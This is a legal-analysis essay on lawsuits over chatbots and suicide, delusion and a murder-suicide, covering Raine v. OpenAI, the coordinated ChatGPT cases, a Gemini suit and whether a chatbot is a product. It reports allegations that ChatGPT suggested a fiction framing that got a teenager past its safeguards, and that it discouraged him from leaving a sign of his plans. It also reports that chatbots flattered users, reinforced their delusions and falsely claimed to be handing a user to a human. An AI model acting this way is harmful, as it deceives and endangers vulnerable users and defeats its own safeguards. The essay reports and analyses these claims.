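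The family does not deny that ChatGPT gave Adam a hotline number several times. They also count 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT, so if both sides' figures are right, it referred him to help about once for every dozen mentions. The number of referrals matters less than what ChatGPT wrote between them. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit concerned with children's online safety, told the PolitiFact reporter Tuquero (2025) that mentioning a hotline while carrying on the conversation "doesn't interrupt harmful engagement". A hotline number is also not a warning about the product, because users learn from it where to find help but not that the chatbot's safeguards may weaken as they keep typing.

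OpenAI says that Adam got around those safeguards, and his parents agree that he sometimes claimed to be "building a character". This is one of the company's better points, because it suggests that he knew he was bypassing a protection. But the New York Times reported in August 2025 that ChatGPT had given him the idea by offering to discuss the subject for fiction. A jury might not blame a 16-year-old much for using a workaround that the product had suggested.

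Both sides also accept that Adam had earlier suicidal thoughts. The family's lawyers quote him telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. In California a cause must be a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning it contributed in more than a trivial way. It need not be the only cause, but it does not count if the same harm would have happened without it. Adam's vulnerability does not excuse OpenAI if ChatGPT made things worse, because a defendant is responsible for the harm it causes even if the injured person was more easily harmed than most. OpenAI has to argue that he would have died anyway. His parents can reply that he had lived with these thoughts for about five years and died seven months after he began using ChatGPT regularly. That timing suggests ChatGPT contributed, but the risk of suicide also rises through the teenage years.

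OpenAI's claim that others ignored Adam rests on what he told ChatGPT. According to Claims Journal (2025), he wrote that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted and that they had ignored his cries for help. His messages show how he saw his situation, but don't establish what anyone else noticed or did. The claim could still save OpenAI money, because under California law each defendant pays only its own share of the damages for losses such as companionship. In a hypothetical case, if a jury valued that loss at $10 million and assigned 20% of the fault to Adam, 30% to other people and 50% to OpenAI, the company would owe $5 million.

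Few people outside the case can check either side's reading of the chats. OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted selected passages that needed more context, and that it had filed the transcripts under seal to limit what became public. It added on December 17 that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed. That choice suggests the parents do not fear wider disclosure, though they too decided which parts to keep private.

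### Terms of use and foreseeable misuse

OpenAI's terms required users under 18 to have a parent's consent. They also prohibited users from bypassing ChatGPT's safeguards or using it for suicide or self-harm, and required them to accept that they relied on it at their "sole risk". OpenAI can use these terms as a contract that limits its liability or as evidence that Adam used ChatGPT in a way the company never intended.

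The contract argument is weak. California lets minors cancel most contracts before they turn 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards. If a minor dies in that period, the heirs or the estate's representative may cancel instead. OpenAI's point about parental consent does not help it, because the rule protects a boy who signed up without his parents' knowledge.

The "sole risk" clause might not bind even an adult on a strict-liability claim. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), the case that established strict product liability in California, the state Supreme Court refused to let manufacturers define the scope of their own responsibility for defective products. A contract can be a stronger defense against a negligence claim, and a valid waiver by the person who died can sometimes defeat the relatives' claim too. So the clause could matter in suits over adult users, especially if a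 court decides that ChatGPT is not a product.

Misuse is a more serious defense because it doesn't depend on a contract. In California, misuse defeats a product claim completely only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it and it was, in effect, the sole cause of the harm. Foreseeable misuse, such as using a chair as a ladder, can reduce the damages but does not excuse the maker. A jury would judge Adam's conduct against that of a reasonably careful person of his age and experience.

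OpenAI will struggle to show that it could not have foreseen a suicidal teenager confiding in ChatGPT. It prohibits using ChatGPT for suicide, so it must have thought of the possibility. Tuquero reports that OpenAI says it has trained its models since early 2023 to steer people who want to hurt themselves towards help. In its August 2024 report on GPT-4o, OpenAI warned that users might form social relationships with the model and need other people less. The Raines' lawyers quote Altman as saying that teenagers use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach".

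### When suicide breaks the chain

American courts have traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause, a voluntary act that breaks the link between an earlier wrong and the death. A California appeal court made an exception in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), where relatives of a man who had killed himself alleged that the defendants had deliberately threatened and humiliated him. The court held that people who intend to cause serious mental distress are liable if that distress is a substantial factor in a suicide, even if the person who died knew what he was doing. It kept a narrower rule for negligence, under which a defendant is liable if its conduct produced a mental condition in which the person could not control the suicidal impulse, but not if the person understood the act and could have held back.

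The Raines allege that OpenAI consciously disregarded the safety of users like their son Adam, but not that it wanted to distress him. Their allegation could support punitive damages but falls short of the intent in *Tate*. Under the narrower rule, they would have to show that ChatGPT helped produce a state in which Adam lost control. The transcripts contain evidence on both sides. Adam discussed his plans over weeks, which looks deliberate. But he died in April, hours after a long night of conversation, when he had named a later date, in August. A jury could see that as a sudden loss of control.

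The family can also answer the objection by comparing OpenAI to hospitals and jails, which can be liable when patients or prisoners kill themselves because preventing suicide is part of their job. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could not use a suicide to excuse the failure of a safeguard meant to prevent suicides. The argument is harder to make against OpenAI because it did not have custody or close control of the person, as hospitals and jails do.

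The Supreme Court of California refused to extend that duty in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). Kenneth Nally, 24, killed himself in 1979 after pastors at a large Los Angeles church counseled him. His parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to professionals. The court ruled that counselors who are not therapists have no duty to make such referrals. It pointed out that earlier cases had involved hospitals treating the person who died. It also worried that liability would discourage people from offering or seeking private help, and noted that the legislature had deliberately exempted the clergy from the licensing rules for therapists.

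OpenAI can draw on much of this. ChatGPT isn't a licensed therapist, many people who use it for comfort would find nobody else to talk to late at night, and a company that feared liability might make it refuse every sad conversation. But Nally's parents complained mainly that the pastors had not done enough, while the Raines allege that ChatGPT gave their son harmful information and discouraged him from letting his family see his distress. The law usually treats making a danger worse more severely than failing to rescue someone from it, and *Nally* doesn't protect a counselor who makes the danger worse.

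The Raines also argue, as part of their unfair-competition claim, that OpenAI practiced psychotherapy without a license. OpenAI has no exemption from licensing like the one for clergy, but this argument is hard to reconcile with the Raines' claim that ChatGPT should have ended the conversation when suicide came up. A good therapist might not do that to a patient. Their lawyers cite a September 2025 open letter in which clinicians recommended a response closer to a referral than a flat refusal, with an immediate message saying that ChatGPT is not human and giving a crisis number.

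A jury may never weigh these points. OpenAI reported that the court had coordinated several mental-health cases about ChatGPT, including Raine. The court appears not to have set a trial date for Raine by early December 2026.

### The base rate

Some ChatGPT users would die by suicide even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. The World Health Organization estimated that about 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, roughly 9 in every 100,000. If 900 million people use ChatGPT and they resemble the world's population, the expected number of deaths among them each year is

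900,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 81,000.

The true figure could be well above or below that, because ChatGPT's users differ from the world's population in age, country and health. But it would still be in the tens of thousands.

Altman used a similar calculation in a September 2025 interview, when he estimated that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked to ChatGPT about suicide and still died. He assumed that a tenth of the world used ChatGPT, so he took a tenth of the world's suicides. The Raines' lawyers quote the figure as an acknowledgment of "an epidemic", but it is almost exactly the base rate, since 81,000 deaths a year is about 1,560 a week. It isn't evidence that ChatGPT caused any of the deaths, or that most of those people talked to it about suicide.

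The base rate matters for general causation, the question of whether a chatbot can cause suicides at all. If one in ten of those 81,000 people had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, there would be 8,100 such transcripts every year, and lawyers could choose the most disturbing. So a few dozen lawsuits, or even a few thousand, would not show that ChatGPT raises the risk of suicide. Researchers would need to compare users with similar people who do not use it.

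Even a good comparison could miss a real effect. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk by 1%, about 810 more people would die each year, but in most national statistics that increase would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. A comparison that did detect the effect would still not prove any one family's case. When an exposure multiplies the risk by *R*, the share of deaths among exposed people that would not otherwise have occurred is (*R* − 1)/*R*, or about 1% when *R* is 1.01. That share exceeds one half, as the "more likely than not" standard requires, only when the risk more than doubles, so all 810 families would lose if courts accepted only population statistics.

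An average can also hide harm that is offset by benefit. Suppose ChatGPT prevented 2,000 suicides a year and caused 1,000. There would be 1,000 fewer suicides overall, and a public-health official might reasonably want more people to use it. Yet 1,000 families would have lost someone because of it. The 2,000 lives saved would count in OpenAI's favor when a jury weighed the risks and benefits of the design, but they wouldn't show whether ChatGPT caused a particular death.

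The base rate therefore does not rebut the Raines' claim, which relies on what ChatGPT wrote to their son. A jury can learn very little about that from the number of other users who died, just as it could not learn from a country's total road deaths whether one car's brakes failed. A jury may not need much statistical evidence that words can contribute to a suicide. In 2017, a Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter for urging her boyfriend to go through with his suicide, and the state's highest court upheld the conviction. Her case differs from the Raines' because Carter was a person who knew him and meant what she said.

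A transcript can't show what Adam would have done if ChatGPT had replied differently, so causation is harder to prove than in a case about failed brakes, which leave physical evidence. ChatGPT's technical answers are disturbing, but OpenAI can argue that he would have found the same facts elsewhere. The family's strongest evidence may be an exchange in which Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, adding, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." If he followed that advice, it removed a specific chance of rescue, and his parents could testify about what they would have done if they had seen the sign.

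### What researchers have measured

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that in a given week about 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed signs of psychosis or mania. Tuquero applied those rates to the 800 million weekly users that Altman had claimed and got 1.2 million and 560,000 people. These figures indicate how common such conversations are, but not whether ChatGPT makes them more common. Each year, about one in twenty American adults reports having seriously considered suicide, so a service this large would receive many messages about suicide whatever its design.

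OpenAI has better evidence than these totals. It could compare how often similar users wrote about suicide before and after GPT-4o came out, or before and after it changed the Model Spec. The Raines allege that OpenAI's internal data showed a sharp rise in mental-health crises after May 2024. They make that claim "on information and belief", which means they expect to prove it but cannot yet document it, and discovery could settle whether it is true.

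In a RAND Corporation study, which Fortune (2025) covered on the day the Raines sued, Ryan McBain and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each, after clinicians had ranked the questions by risk. All three chatbots refused to answer the six most dangerous questions, but ChatGPT and Claude often answered those just below that level, and none of the three reliably distinguished between the middle levels. The researchers asked each question on its own, so they could not detect the weakening of safeguards over long conversations that OpenAI described.

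Joshua Au Yeung and colleagues tested longer exchanges in *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025). They ran eight models through 16 scripted conversations of 12 turns each, in which a simulated user became steadily more delusional. All the models reinforced delusions to some extent, and they offered a safety intervention in only about a third of the turns that called for one. The study makes it plausible that a chatbot could deepen a delusion, but because its users were simulated, it can't show how often that happens to people.

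Evidence about people is more limited. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026) searched the psychiatric records of nearly 54,000 patients in one Danish region and found 38 whose notes suggested that chatbot use had harmed them, most often by worsening delusions. The search probably missed cases, because clinicians do not routinely ask about chatbots. But patients who are already becoming psychotic may build a delusion around anything they encounter, so the records can't show whether the chatbot caused the harm.

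Surveys have the same problem. In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, Roy Perlis and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 21,000 people and found that daily users of AI had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. But depression might lead people to use chatbots as easily as chatbot use might lead to depression. In a four-week experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT and different kinds of conversation. Those who chose to use it most were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end. But the researchers did not assign how much people used it, and they had no comparison group without a chatbot.

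The best evidence of benefit comes from a trial of Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, that Michael Heinz and colleagues published in 2025. In the trial, 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders either used Therabot for four weeks or joined a waiting list. Depression scores fell by about half in the Therabot group, far more than on the waiting list. However, clinical experts had helped write Therabot's training material, and staff monitored the conversations and stepped in when a message raised a safety concern. Adam had neither protection when he used ChatGPT. In an earlier survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, 3% said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. That figure is self-reported, and people the app hadn't helped were less likely to be around to take the survey.

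None of these studies measured suicides. A trial that did would need about 260,000 people in each of two groups for a year to have a good chance of detecting even a doubling of the risk, from 9 to 18 in 100,000. No ethics board would approve assigning suicidal teenagers to an unsafe version. Expert witnesses will therefore have to argue from tests of chatbots' replies, clinical cases and what psychologists know about how people influence one another. That evidence makes it plausible that chatbots harm some users, more clearly for delusions than for suicide. It can't show how many users chatbots harm, or whether they harm more than they help.

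### A 13-year-old and Gemini

In November 2026, the parents of a 13-year-old girl, whom the lawyers in the case call Emma, sued Google over Gemini in Santa Clara County, California. An AFP report in The New Indian Express, *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026), dates the filing two days earlier than her lawyers do. It describes the suit as the first known negligence case over AI on Chromebooks, the laptops that many American schools hand out.

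According to the EdTech Law Center, which represents the family, Gemini appeared in Emma's Google search results on her school laptop, though she had not looked for it. She began using it heavily in December 2025, and by March she was exchanging thousands of messages a month. It allegedly told her she had several severe psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide and funeral, and coached her in hiding her distress. A former school counselor, who still received alerts from misconfigured monitoring software, warned the family. Her mother logged into Emma's account and watched her write a suicide note, and her father reached her in time. These are allegations in a month-old case, and no court appears to have ruled on them.

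OpenAI's main arguments against the Raines would be harder for Google to use. Emma's lawyers say that she had no history of mental illness, so Google could not point to earlier suicidal thoughts unless it found evidence of them. Accusing her of misusing the chatbot would be awkward because she did not seek it out and the school issued the computer. And because she survived and her injury is the crisis itself, the court need not decide whether a suicide breaks the causal chain.

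Causation would still be difficult to prove. Emma's lawyers stress that her decline began the month Google released a new model, Gemini 3 Flash, which a nonprofit research group had given failing marks on dozens of measures of how it handled young people's mental health. But depression often first appears in the early teens, and among millions of students, some will become ill in the same month as any product launch. The chatbot's alleged diagnoses are stronger evidence, because if they led Emma to believe she was seriously ill, her own words would show its influence.

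Emma also has a claim that Adam's parents did not have. California's Companion Chatbot Law, which took effect in 2026, requires operators to have a protocol for preventing suicidal content and lets injured users sue. A statutory duty avoids the problem of *Nally*, though Google can dispute whether an AI feature in a search engine is a companion chatbot. If the case reaches trial, Emma, unlike any witness in *Raine*, can also tell the jury which messages she believed and what she did because of them.

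## The coordinated ChatGPT cases and whether a chatbot is a product

The Raines' suit is now one of the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. The plaintiffs in the seven suits of November 2025 asked for one judge to handle their cases and the Raines' together. OpenAI supported the request, but the Raines opposed including their case. Judge Stephen Murphy heard the request on January 30, 2026, and granted it four days later in San Francisco County Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). The order covered twelve cases from four counties, including four added after the original request. One of those four was the suit over the killing of Suzanne Adams, brought for her estate by First County Bank, which also opposed coordination.

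The plaintiffs probably disagreed about delay. Murphy's order paused every case until a new judge took over, barring discovery motions and further argument over whether the complaints were legally adequate. The Raines had sued ten weeks before the November plaintiffs and had more progress to lose. The order gave OpenAI the pause it had separately requested in a motion due to be heard that month.

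Coordinated cases remain separate lawsuits, unlike the claims in a class action, and each family can still have its own trial. The petitioners relied on a California appeal ruling that favored coordinating about 600 breast-implant suits even though the patients had sued different manufacturers over different designs. The ChatGPT cases had more in common, and the petitioners wanted to avoid questioning the same people repeatedly. They estimated that preparing eight cases for trial would require testimony from at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses.

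Judge Ethan Schulman of the same court now runs the proceeding. At a hearing on July 24, 2026, plaintiffs' lawyers told him that the number of suits could soon grow from about two dozen to 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). By December 1 there were 33 suits. In August, Schulman appointed four lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs, a fifth as liaison and a six-member steering committee. He warned that he would reorganize them if they couldn't cooperate, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

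### What the cases have in common

All eight original cases concern GPT-4o and injuries in or after April 2025, according to the petition. The plaintiffs object to its constant availability and to the features that the Raines blame, such as its memory and flattery. They also allege that OpenAI released it without reasonable safety testing. The petitioners' lawyers concluded that, apart from a few points such as the users' ages and which of them had died, there were no "appreciable differences" between the cases. That fairly describes the evidence about OpenAI, but each family still has to prove how ChatGPT affected one particular person.

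The cases have also become more varied as new ones have been filed. Zane Shamblin was 23, and his parents blame the change to GPT-4o for his mental illness and death. Mathias Habib was 15 and had no history of mental health problems, according to a press release by Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family. His father says that ChatGPT drew his son into philosophy and convinced him that a thoughtful person is bound to suffer. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) reports that the father counted 32 uses of "eudaimonia", the Greek idea of a life well lived, and "flourishing" in three sessions. According to Focal News, the suit alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when Mathias asked in late March 2026 whether he should kill himself.

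OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so Mathias was probably talking to a later model in the weeks before he died. His lawyers still expect his case to join a proceeding that they describe as being about GPT-4o's design and deployment. If it does, evidence that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's launch in May 2024 would help the Shamblins much more than the Habibs. The Habibs would need to show that the later model had the same defect. That could make their case more damaging to OpenAI, because the company could not then describe GPT-4o as a mistake that it had since corrected.

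### What turns on the word "product"

National Law Review points out that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service" in its filings, although the title of the proceeding refers to it as a product. The distinction matters because strict liability covers only products. If ChatGPT is a service, the families lose their two strict-liability claims and the shifted burden of proof under *Barker*, and they would have to prove that OpenAI was careless. The "sole risk" clause in OpenAI's terms could also become a stronger defense.

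Some plaintiffs have also sued Microsoft, so whether a chatbot is a product matters to it too. Strict liability can apply to any business that helps bring a defective product to consumers, even if it did not design the product. It normally does not apply to a business that only invested in the maker, so the plaintiffs would need to show that Microsoft did more than invest.

OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is not a product starts from how people use it. They send text to OpenAI's computers and get back a newly written answer, not a physical object. OpenAI also changes the software continually. In *Murphy v. E.R. Squibb & Sons* (1985), the Supreme Court of California refused to hold a pharmacy strictly liable for a harmful drug it had dispensed, because a pharmacist who fills a prescription is mainly providing a service.

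The families can reply that a pharmacist applies professional judgment to one patient at a time. By OpenAI's count in August 2025, about 700 million people used ChatGPT each week, and no professional considered any of their questions. The usual reasons for strict liability apply fairly well to such a system. Users can't inspect it, and the company that trained it knows most about its dangers and can spread the cost of injuries across all its customers. I expect a court to find this argument persuasive for parts of the system that work identically for everyone, and less so for the words of a particular answer.

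The older cases on books make a similar distinction. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after trusting an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court, applying California law, held that the information in the book was not a product. It contrasted the encyclopedia with flight charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much as they use a compass. It also suggested that software that fails to work as designed might belong with the charts. ChatGPT resembles the encyclopedia when it explains Stoicism to a schoolboy, but it is closer to a flight chart when it fails to detect that he is in danger, as it is supposed to do.

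A ruling that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product would not end the cases, because the families have also pleaded negligence, and a company that provides a service must still take reasonable care. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) nonetheless treats the service argument as potentially decisive. One later complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, adds a claim of "negligent undertaking", under which someone who takes on the job of protecting others must do it carefully, whether or not a product is involved.

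A negligence trial would focus on how OpenAI tested and released GPT-4o, which under strict liability matters mainly for punitive damages. The Lines complaint alleges that Sam Altman overruled OpenAI's safety team and that the company squeezed months of testing into one week. OpenAI answers that the model passed thorough mental-health testing.

### The whole platform or each feature

Courts have already taken two approaches to whether social media is a product. According to Sanchez (2026) in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, courts classify an entire piece of software in some rulings and look only at the alleged defect in others.

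*Jacobs v. Meta* (2023) took the first approach. Angela Underwood Jacobs sued after an extremist shot and killed her brother, a federal security officer, in Oakland in 2020. She alleged that Facebook had helped bring the gunman and his accomplice together. A California trial judge dismissed her negligent-design claim, reasoning that Facebook, as a platform "that connects its users", is more like a service than a product. OpenAI can cite the ruling, but its reasoning fits ChatGPT poorly because ChatGPT's users talk to software, not to one another.

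Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California took the second approach in November 2023, in the federal litigation over young people's addiction to social media. She asked whether each feature the plaintiffs had challenged resembled part of a physical product or was closer to an idea, and declined to decide whether Instagram or TikTok as a whole was a product. She found missing parental controls, for example, comparable to a missing child lock on a medicine bottle. Conway took a similar approach in *Garcia*, ruling that Character.AI was a product only so far as the claims concerned its design.

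Carolyn Kuhl, another California judge, manages the state's coordinated social-media cases in Los Angeles. In October 2023 she took a third position, holding that the platforms were not products but letting the young plaintiffs sue for negligence. These rulings all come from trial courts, so none of them binds Schulman.

The feature-by-feature method seems better for chatbots. A single label for ChatGPT would have to cover things as different as a poem, a stored medical detail and an age check. But the method works only if a plaintiff can separate the feature from the chatbot's words, which is easier for some alleged defects than for others.

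### Memory, agreement and the missing stop

Michael Lines's complaint is a useful test because it combines three of the most common allegations. Lines, a 34-year-old Californian, learned in 2024 that he had bipolar disorder. He survived a suicide attempt in March 2025. He alleges that GPT-4o encouraged his belief that he was Jesus Christ for weeks beforehand.

Of the three, persistent memory looks most like a component. It stores data and works the same way whatever the subject, and OpenAI could switch it off without deciding what ChatGPT may say. A judge who followed Gonzalez Rogers would probably treat it as a product. Proving it defective would be harder. Lines had told ChatGPT about his diagnosis and medication by the fall of 2024, and his lawyers say that OpenAI used such details to keep him coming back. But a system that remembers a user's bipolar disorder can also more easily recognize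 a manic episode. The safer alternative might be to keep the memory and have the chatbot use it to be more cautious.

Agreement with the user is much harder to classify. When Lines wrote that he feared he was "in a crazy delusion", ChatGPT allegedly described a "powerful spiritual awakening" and told him that doubt was part of the journey. The agreement is in the wording of the replies, so there is no separate part of the software to remove. A court that called it a defect would also have to say when a chatbot must disagree, which is difficult because many people hold religious beliefs that others would call delusions.

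The families' best reply is that agreeableness is a general property of a model, which its maker can increase or reduce on every subject at once. OpenAI reduced it in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The Lines complaint quotes OpenAI's admission that the replies were "overly supportive but disingenuous". The episode supports the families' argument but is weak evidence about Lines's own case, since OpenAI released the update about four weeks after his suicide attempt.

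The lack of an automatic stop in a crisis falls between the two. Such a stop would resemble a machine's cutoff switch because, once triggered, it would do the same thing whatever the user believes. Gonzalez Rogers held that Section 230 barred product claims over the lack of default time limits on social media, because such limits would restrict the publication of other people's posts. That reasoning applies poorly to a chatbot that writes its own text. OpenAI's stronger objection is that a chatbot's stop would depend on interpreting what someone means, whereas a machine's cutoff responds to a physical event.

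Shamblin's parents make a related allegation that the method would treat differently. They say that ChatGPT stayed in the conversation and falsely told their son it was handing him over to a person, according to McGuireWoods. The lack of a handoff is a missing function, but the false message is a statement, so a claim over it fits more naturally under the law of deception or negligence.

A judge might therefore allow the product claims about memory and the missing stop mechanism to proceed but reject the one about agreement. The jury would then have to decide whether the remaining defects caused the injury, even though the user experienced a single conversation. This would help OpenAI, which could blame the injury on whatever the judge had excluded. It would help less if the judge followed Conway, who reasoned that the harmful exchanges were possible only because of the design.

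### No ruling yet

Whether ChatGPT is a product remains undecided. As of early December 2026, Schulman appears not to have ruled on a demurrer on that question, chosen any bellwether cases or set a trial date. Another court may decide first whether a chatbot is a product. In May, Google asked a court in San Jose to dismiss a father's suit over his son's suicide, arguing that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are unsuited to product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on that motion yet.

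The choice of bellwethers will matter because the facts of the cases differ so much. OpenAI would presumably prefer a plaintiff such as Lines, who had a diagnosis and an earlier brain injury, so that it could offer the jury another explanation. The families might prefer a teenager with no psychiatric history. A verdict in either case would be a poor guide to what the other is worth, so judges usually schedule several such trials.

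### What the social-media trials offer as a model

Kuhl's proceeding in Los Angeles is the nearest precedent, and some of the same lawyers are involved. In its first trial, a young woman known as K.G.M. alleged that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health. In March 2026, the jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing their platforms, had failed to warn of the danger and had been a substantial factor in her injuries. It awarded $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta, and $3 million in punitive damages. The total was $4.2 million against Meta and $1.8 million against YouTube.

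SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains that the product claims never reached that jury because Kuhl had ruled that the platforms were not products. So the families suing OpenAI could fail to show that ChatGPT is a product and still win at trial, including punitive damages. The post nevertheless urges California's courts to extend product liability to platform features, as they once adapted the law to mass-produced goods. The verdict makes that change less urgent, since negligence law provided a remedy without it. But K.G.M.'s lawyers had to prove what Meta and YouTube knew, which takes years of discovery that few people could afford alone.

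K.G.M.'s case also resembles the chatbot suits on causation. Meta blamed other troubles in her life, much as OpenAI points to Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts, but the jury still found that the design had contributed substantially to her harm. Another jury could decide differently, however, and K.G.M., unlike Raine, was alive to testify.

The schedule is less encouraging for the families, because the lead case in Los Angeles dates from 2022 and the first verdict took almost four years. At that speed, counting from the Raines' complaint, the first verdict in the ChatGPT cases would come in about 2029. Kuhl now has nearly 3,000 cases. She planned a second trial for October 2026 and set the next round for March 16, 2027, with three cases that must all be ready to go ahead, according to Daily Journal's *Judge sets two new social media addiction trials for 2027*.

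Defendants can also end a lawsuit by settling. YouTube settled privately in June 2026, and Meta made a separate deal with state attorneys general in August.

A California appeals ruling in November 2026 limits who can sue. Four school districts, in California, Florida, Washington and Rhode Island, had claimed that social media harmed their students' mental health and so cost the schools money. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that the appeals court agreed with the trial court that the districts could not sue for negligence or nuisance. Kuhl had rejected such claims in 2024 because the districts' losses came from injuries to other people. Schools that spend more on counselors because of chatbots would face the same objection, but bereaved parents don't, because the wrongful-death statute expressly gives them a claim.

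### What legislatures have done

California has passed two laws that affect these cases, but neither settles whether a chatbot is a product. AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI therefore can't escape liability by saying that nobody wrote the sentences ChatGPT produced. The law still lets OpenAI dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame other people.

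SB 243, the companion-chatbot law that Emma's family invokes against Google, took effect on the same day. It requires operators to have a protocol for suicidal users. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. An injured person can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law applies whether the chatbot is a product or a service, so a plaintiff who can use it does not have to argue over which it is.

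Few of the current plaintiffs can rely on the California law. Shamblin and Adam Raine died before it took effect. Mathias Habib died afterwards, but in Lebanon, so OpenAI could argue that a California statute doesn't protect him. It could also argue that the law doesn't cover ChatGPT because it is a general-purpose tool. The law covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, and it exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. Many people use ChatGPT for company as well as work, so the exemption looks too narrow to cover it.

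Congress could decide by statute whether a chatbot is a product. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court for defective design or inadequate warnings. It would also stop developers from using contract terms to waive that liability. Congress appears not to have passed it by early December 2026. Defense lawyers may cite the bill as a sign that existing law does not treat AI as a product, though legislators often write bills to clarify existing law.

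Federal action could also help the companies. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court and called for legislation to override them, with an exception for child safety. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, and Congress appears not to have passed that legislation. Even a law overriding state AI rules might not affect most of the claims before Schulman, because negligence and product liability are general rules that long predate AI. A bill that explicitly limited AI developers' liability would be a greater concern for the families' lawyers.

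## Killings by chatbot users and the duty to people outside the conversation

The estate of Suzanne Adams, who never used ChatGPT, is suing as part of the coordinated proceeding in San Francisco. Most of the other plaintiffs there are suing over what the chatbot told the person who died or fell ill, but Adams was killed by someone who had talked to it. A negligence claim by her estate, or by the victims of shootings at a Florida university and a Canadian school, depends on whether a chatbot company owes any duty to people it has never dealt with and whether it shares responsibility for a crime its user committed.

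### The deaths of Suzanne Adams and her son

Adams lived in Greenwich, Connecticut, with her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former tech worker. Police said that in early August 2025 he beat and strangled her and then killed himself. He had posted hours of YouTube videos in which he scrolled through his conversations with ChatGPT. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports that ChatGPT told him that he was not mentally ill and that his mother was monitoring him, and agreed that she and a friend had tried to poison him through his car's vents.

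The published conversations contain no specific discussion of Soelberg killing his mother or himself. The estate alleges that OpenAI has declined to hand over the full chat history, so for now it claims that ChatGPT turned Soelberg against his mother, not that it helped him plan her death. OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and said it was still improving how ChatGPT recognizes distress and calms such conversations, but it did not respond to the specific allegations.

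First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Microsoft in state court on December 11, 2025. On December 29, Emily Lyons, who administers Soelberg's estate, sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco. Both estates plead design defect, failure to warn, unfair competition, wrongful death and a survival claim. In March 2026, OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss or pause Lyons's case, arguing that it duplicated the state litigation and would waste the court's resources (Mealey's, *OpenAI Says State Action Should Take Lead In ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Case*, 2026). A federal court can defer to a parallel state case in this way only in "exceptional" circumstances (Daily Journal, 2026).

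Judge Richard Seeborg refused on April 13. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes him as writing that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death was "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it did so in a way that caused her son's suicide. A chatbot might give a crisis line to every user who mentions suicide and still agree with one of them that his mother is poisoning him. That design would help protect the user from suicide but would still put his mother in danger. Seeborg made a similar point about failure to warn, which depends on what the company knew. Evidence that OpenAI knew about suicidal users would help Soelberg's estate more than his mother's.

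The order decided only that the federal case need not wait for the state one. OpenAI may have to defend itself over the same conversations before two juries, which could reach different results. Soelberg's estate faces the same difficulty as the Raines in proving what caused a suicide, while his mother's estate has to show that OpenAI is liable for her death even though Soelberg killed her.

A strict-liability claim does not require Adams to have been a customer. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the Supreme Court of California allowed bystanders to sue over defective products, reasoning that they need more protection than buyers because they have no chance to inspect or refuse the product. If California law applies and ChatGPT is a product, her estate can avoid much of the argument about duty, but otherwise that argument becomes central.

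### The general rule and the Florida shooting

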